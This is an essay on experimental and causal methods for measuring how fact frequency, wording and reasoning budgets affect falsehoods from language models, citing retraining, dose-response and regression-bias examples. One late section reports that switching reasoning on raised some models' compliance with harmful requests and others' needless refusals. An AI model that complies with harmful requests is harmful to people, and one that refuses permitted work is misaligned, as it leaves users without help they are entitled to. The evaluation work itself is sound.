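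### Removing documents and retraining

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues ran the classic experiment in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023). They counted a training document as relevant to a question if it mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. In the recorded data, the largest BLOOM model's accuracy rose from 25% to over 55% as the number of relevant documents increased from 10 to 10,000.

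To test whether the documents were responsible, they trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. They then sampled 100 trivia questions from each tenfold range of relevant-document counts, deleted every relevant document and retrained the model. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on questions with few, which both models mostly got wrong.

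The deletions removed about 30% of the text, so the second model had 30% fewer training steps and was slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues responded by scoring only the questions whose documents they had removed, but a general decline would lower accuracy on those questions too. A better correction would have compared them with equally common questions whose documents remained. The deletions were also imprecise. In a hand-checked sample, only 33% of the "relevant" documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful. The drop for common facts is probably too large for these problems to explain, but the experiment compares plenty of documents with almost none, so it doesn't measure the effect of, say, doubling a fact's frequency.

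Researchers who train models from scratch can choose how often each passage appears in the training text. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes 12 groups of 2,810 book excerpts, which appeared between 1 and 128 times. The groups were equally easy for an earlier model to predict. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) used the same range of repetitions with groups of 500 randomly sampled passages. Both studies are experiments on frequency in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, but they measure whether a model can reproduce a passage rather than whether it produces falsehoods. Repeating them with invented facts in place of the excerpts would directly test rarity's effect on falsehood.

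Such a test would have to prevent spillover, where changing how often one document appears also changes what the model learns from others. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) raises this problem for Pythia, a family of open models whose developers randomly held some documents out of training. Comparing the included and held-out documents works like a randomised trial, unless the model learns part of a held-out document from a similar one it was trained on. This is especially likely with facts, because many documents can state the same fact. Using invented people with no connection to each other reduces the risk.

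### The frequency-dose experiment

Tong and colleagues varied frequency in five steps, or doses. They invented 50 pairs of people and wrote 40 training sentences about each person. Some sentences linked the person to one of two invented institutions, B and F, and the rest contained neutral facts. One member of each pair appeared more often with B and the other more often with F, except at a dose of 0, where each link appeared in 2 sentences. At the highest dose, the weak link still appeared in 2 sentences and the strong link in 28.

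After training, the model saw short biographies of both people and had to pick the one who matched a description. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, so the answer depended on another fact. The researchers then swapped B for F in the prompt and measured how far this shifted the model's preference towards the wrong name. They calculated this preference as the logarithm of the wrong name's likelihood relative to the right one's, averaged per token.

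| Dose | Sentences with the strong link | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 0.131 | 0.014 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 28 | 0.232 | 0.064 | 0.564 |
| Slope over all five doses | | 0.221 | 0.054 | 0.531 |

At the highest dose, swapping the institution multiplied the wrong name's relative likelihood per token by about 1.76 in Ministral and 1.07 in Llama. The slope was positive in all nine runs, three for each model, so the direction is well supported. The size is much less certain, since Llama's slope ranged from 0.020 to 0.099 depending only on the random seed.

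The experiment also isolates only one part of what rarity usually means. The dose changes how strongly one association competes with another, but every person appears in 40 sentences at every dose, so nobody becomes more obscure. A shift in preference towards the wrong name also may not raise the rate of false answers, because the model can still choose the right name.

The researchers began with finished models and trained only the last four blocks of layers, for two passes through the 4,000 sentences. They say that this does not reconstruct pretraining, where mentions of a fact are scattered among billions of unrelated sentences and all the layers change. In the experiment, the mentions arrive together at the end of training, when the model has already learned language and has little time to forget them. The experiment shows that relative frequency can change a model's preferences, and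 together with the retraining result it makes a similar effect in pretraining quite likely. But I would not use its slopes in a formula for dividing blame, especially since the same sentences produced slopes that differ tenfold between models of about the same size.

A cheaper option is to estimate the effect of frequency without any training, as Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) did in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*. They drew a causal diagram of how facts, phrasing and word counts lead to a prediction, and used it to identify the confounders Z. The estimated effect of setting X is then

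P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The formula compares predictions among cases with the same confounders, then averages these comparisons, weighting each by how common its cases are. An analysis of 32 models using this formula found that how often a subject and an object occur together influences the prediction. But the formula gives a causal effect only if the causal diagram is right, and a confounder missing from the diagram biases the result as it would in a regression.

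### Matched facts and invented entities

Some designs hold either the fact or its frequency constant. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) stated the same fact in both directions. If Diego Maradona has a brother called Raúl, then Raúl has a brother called Diego, so the two statements can't differ in truth or in how obscure the fact is. The researchers counted names in the public training text of the OLMo models and chose pairs with one famous and one obscure member.

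In 1,005 married couples, one spouse's name appeared at least 100,000 times and the other's fewer than 1,000. OLMo2-32B recognised 70.9% of these marriages when the question began with the famous spouse and 45.0% when it began with the obscure one. When both spouses were famous, the figures were 66.6% and 67.3%, not a significant difference. For siblings, the gap also shrank steadily as the obscure name became more common.

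However, all the statements were true, so a model that is simply more likely to say "yes" after a famous name would produce the same gap. Adding false statements about marriages between similar pairs would test this. The design also shows only the effect of name order, not the overall effect of rarity, because the fact is equally rare in both directions.

Asking about invented entities holds frequency constant at zero. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models questions about made-up subjects, such as which country "Tedoso Hall" is in. The questions covered 15 kinds of relation, with 200 questions for each. A search ruled out accidental matches with real names for all but five of the 3,000 questions. Because the subjects are made up, the right response is to decline, and any definite answer is a fabrication.

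Fabrication still varied a lot between relations. It was more common when a single linear formula could convert the model's internal representation of a subject into that of the answer, which worked better for landmarks and their countries than for companies and their chief executives. The correlation between how well the formula worked and how often the model fabricated was between 0.58 and 0.84. With only 15 relations, this is suggestive, and the researchers couldn't observe how often each relation appears in training. Questions about equally unknown subjects can differ greatly in risk, so a developer sampling questions across bands of rarity should use the same mix of relations in every band.

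Invented entities are useful for measuring the effects of wording and budget without interference from rarity, but the results apply only to subjects the model has no information about.

### Setting a budget and observing a length

A developer can set a budget that limits a model's reasoning, but the length of the reasoning also depends on the question and on what the model has already written. If the developer assigns budgets at random, comparing results across budgets gives the causal effect of the budget. Comparing long and short reasoning within one budget is still observational, so hard questions and failed approaches can confound it.

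*Predictable Compression Failures* (2025) similarly distinguishes what was randomised from what was only measured. The experiment randomised how many supporting passages a prompt contained, from none to three, while holding the prompt's length constant. The hallucination rate fell by 17.6 percentage points. The experiment also estimated how much information the passages gave the model. The paper describes the number of passages as the randomised treatment and this estimate as a measured mediator.

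A developer who also assumes that the budget affects falsehoods only through length can estimate the effect of length by dividing the budget's effect on falsehoods by its effect on length. Zhao and colleagues found that raising GPT-5 mini's effort setting lengthened its reasoning from about 300 tokens to 3,300 and raised its rate of false answers by over 15 points, or roughly half a point per 100 tokens. The assumption is doubtful here, because an effort setting may also change how readily a model commits to an answer.

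The way of limiting the reasoning can matter too. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, studied whether models take "some boys play" to mean that not all of them do, as most listeners would. The outcome is interpretation and not falsehood, but the design is a good model for others because it tests several budgets on one unchanged model. For Qwen3-8B, the share of these everyday readings changed as follows, in percentage points, compared with no reasoning:

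| Reasoning budget | "Some" means "not all" | "Or" means "not both" |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | +37.2 | +4.0 |
| 512 tokens | +5.1 | −15.2 |
| 1,024 tokens | −21.8 | −31.3 |
| Until the model stops | −28.2 | −36.4 |

A developer who tested only a 512-token budget would conclude that reasoning hardly affects "some", and a straight line fitted to all the budgets would miss the initial rise. Switching reasoning off isn't a neutral baseline. When Kou and colleagues used an artificially emptied reasoning section as the baseline instead of the model's own off switch, the last figure for "some" became −39.7. It is better to include several budgets above zero and treat "off" as a separate condition.

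Asking a model to think step by step is a poor substitute for setting a reasoning budget, because it changes the prompt's wording as well as the length of the reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) found that such prompts usually improved accuracy, but that results varied between versions of the prompt. On one set of common-sense questions, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 90.2% to 95.0% with a plain step-by-step prompt but fell to 89.9% with one that asked the model to break the problem into parts.

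### Results in both directions

Experiments that vary reasoning effort have found more falsehoods, fewer falsehoods and no change:

| Experiment | Model | Change in reasoning | Change in false answers, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, short factual questions | gpt-oss-20b | Low to high effort | +25 |
| Zhao and colleagues, short factual questions | o3-mini | Low to high effort | +12 |
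| Zhao and colleagues, short factual questions | Grok-3 mini | Low to high effort | −4.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues, short factual questions | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 530 to 1,580 tokens | −12 |
| Hu and colleagues, names only | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low to high effort | −17.7 |
| Hu and colleagues, names only | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low to high effort | +0.7 |

*HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that checks answers against a fully specified artificial world, adds two results in which reasoning barely changed the rate of false answers. GPT-5.5's rate was 4.8% both with reasoning off and at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at low effort and was the same at maximum effort, so the small rise came from switching reasoning on, not from adding more of it. Most of the rise was in questions about cause and effect, where errors went from 19.7% to 27.1%.

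The same Claude model therefore benefited greatly from extra effort on one task and not at all on another. Recalling which scientist won a prize and tracking events in an artificial world are different tasks, so developers have no reason to expect reasoning length to have a single effect that they could look up.

Some of the decreases reflect more caution rather than better knowledge. Zhao and colleagues found that in 93.1% of the cases where Grok-3 mini stopped giving a false answer to a short factual question, it declined to answer instead of answering correctly.

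A small net change can also result from larger changes in opposite directions. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compares the same models with reasoning on and off and finds that reasoning recovers some answers the model had missed but overturns others that were correct. Comparisons between different models are less reliable. Jung and Gonen found that reasoning models fabricated more than non-reasoning ones on invented terms, but given their result for gpt-oss-20b, other differences in training probably explain the gap.

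The results for harmful answers conflict as well. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful requests and found that switching reasoning on raised the rate of harmful answers at all three sizes tested. The rate rose from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32-billion-parameter model. *SafeRBench* (2025) also tested Qwen3 models and found that reasoning increased risk in the smallest and largest but reduced it in the mid-sized ones. The two studies used different requests and scoring, which may be enough to explain the disagreement.

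Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested models on both harmful requests and harmless ones that a cautious model might wrongly refuse. They sampled 32 answers to each request with reasoning on and 32 with it off. The usual outcome was the same for 70% to 97% of requests. Where it changed, Qwen3-8B and two other models complied more with both harmful and harmless requests when reasoning was on, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Reasoning moved each model along the trade-off between harm and needless refusal without improving both. If the experiment had used only harmful requests, reasoning would have appeared to make GPT-OSS-20B safer, and the increase in needless refusals would not have shown up.

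They could also use a model's internal state at the first reasoning token to predict whether it would refuse, with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. If the outcome is largely settled that early, most of what follows can't have much influence on it, and a correlation between length and harm would need another explanation.

### Why observed length is a bad control

Controlling for observed reasoning length in the regression can bias the estimated effect of wording, even when the wording was randomised, because the length partly results from the wording.

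The more obvious problem is that length may be a mediator, in which case holding it constant removes part of the wording's effect. The other problem arises even if length does nothing. Suppose a model sometimes gets stuck on a failed approach, which both lengthens its reasoning and makes errors more likely. In standardised units, let

length = 0.6 × wording + 0.6 × stuck + error

falsehood = 0.3 × wording + 0.4 × stuck + error

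where the wording is random and unrelated to getting stuck. A regression of falsehood on wording alone gives the correct effect, 0.3. Adding length changes the results:

| | True effect | Estimate without length | Estimate with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading wording | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| Reasoning length | 0 | – | 0.375 |

This happens because leading wording lengthens the reasoning, so a neutral attempt of the same length as a leading one must have become long for some other reason, often because the model was stuck. The neutral attempts in this comparison are therefore unusually error-prone, which hides most of the damage done by leading wording. If leading wording shortened the reasoning by the same amount, the comparison would overstate the damage, and the estimate would be 0.525. Neither randomising the wording nor using a larger sample removes this bias.

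The simplest remedy is to leave observed length out of the analysis and report the effect of wording on length separately. The analysis then gives the total effect of wording. In a crossed experiment, the developer can also estimate the effect of wording at each assigned budget. Anyone who needs exactly equal lengths can cut off the reasoning after a set number of tokens and make the model answer, as Kou and colleagues did to find where their models' interpretations changed. But an answer from unfinished reasoning may differ from any the model would give in normal use.

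Discarding runs that reach the token limit causes the same kind of bias, because it selects runs by length. It is safer to count unfinished runs as a separate outcome and give a range. If 20% of runs don't finish and 10% of the others produce a falsehood, the overall falsehood rate is between 8% and 28%, depending on how the unfinished runs would have ended.

### Interactions and the choice of levels

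Random assignment leaves interactions undivided. In Claude's results on the scientist questions, treating the four conditions as equally common, the variance of the error rate splits into three parts:

| Source | Share of the variance between conditions |
|---|---|
| Supplying the profiles | 59% |
| Reasoning effort | 21% |
| Interaction | 20% |

The interaction belongs to both factors, since extra effort helps only when the profiles are missing. Shapley effects split it equally, which gives the profiles 69% in total and effort 31%. Proportional marginal effects give 66% and 34%. The two methods disagree much less here than they do for correlated factors, but choosing between them is still a matter of convention.

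Shares from an experiment depend on the levels the developer chose, just as shares from recorded data depend on the sample. Suppose strongly leading wording raises the falsehood rate by 20 points over neutral wording, a large reasoning budget raises it by 10 over a small one, and the two don't interact. With two levels of each, wording accounts for 80% of the explained variance. If the developer adds a mildly leading version that raises the rate by 10 points over neutral, wording's share falls to 73%, because a third of the prompts now have a wording effect midway between the two extremes.

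Effects in percentage points don't have this problem, so they belong beside the shares in any report. For Claude, they are:

| Change | Effect on the error rate, points | Shapley share of the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the profiles, at low effort | −23.7 | 69% |
| Supply the profiles, at high effort | −6.2 | 69% |
| Raise the effort, names only | −17.7 | 31% |
| Raise the effort, profiles supplied | −0.2 | 31% |

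A developer who saw only the 31% might pay for high effort on every question. The effects show that high effort would help very little when the prompt already contains the profiles.
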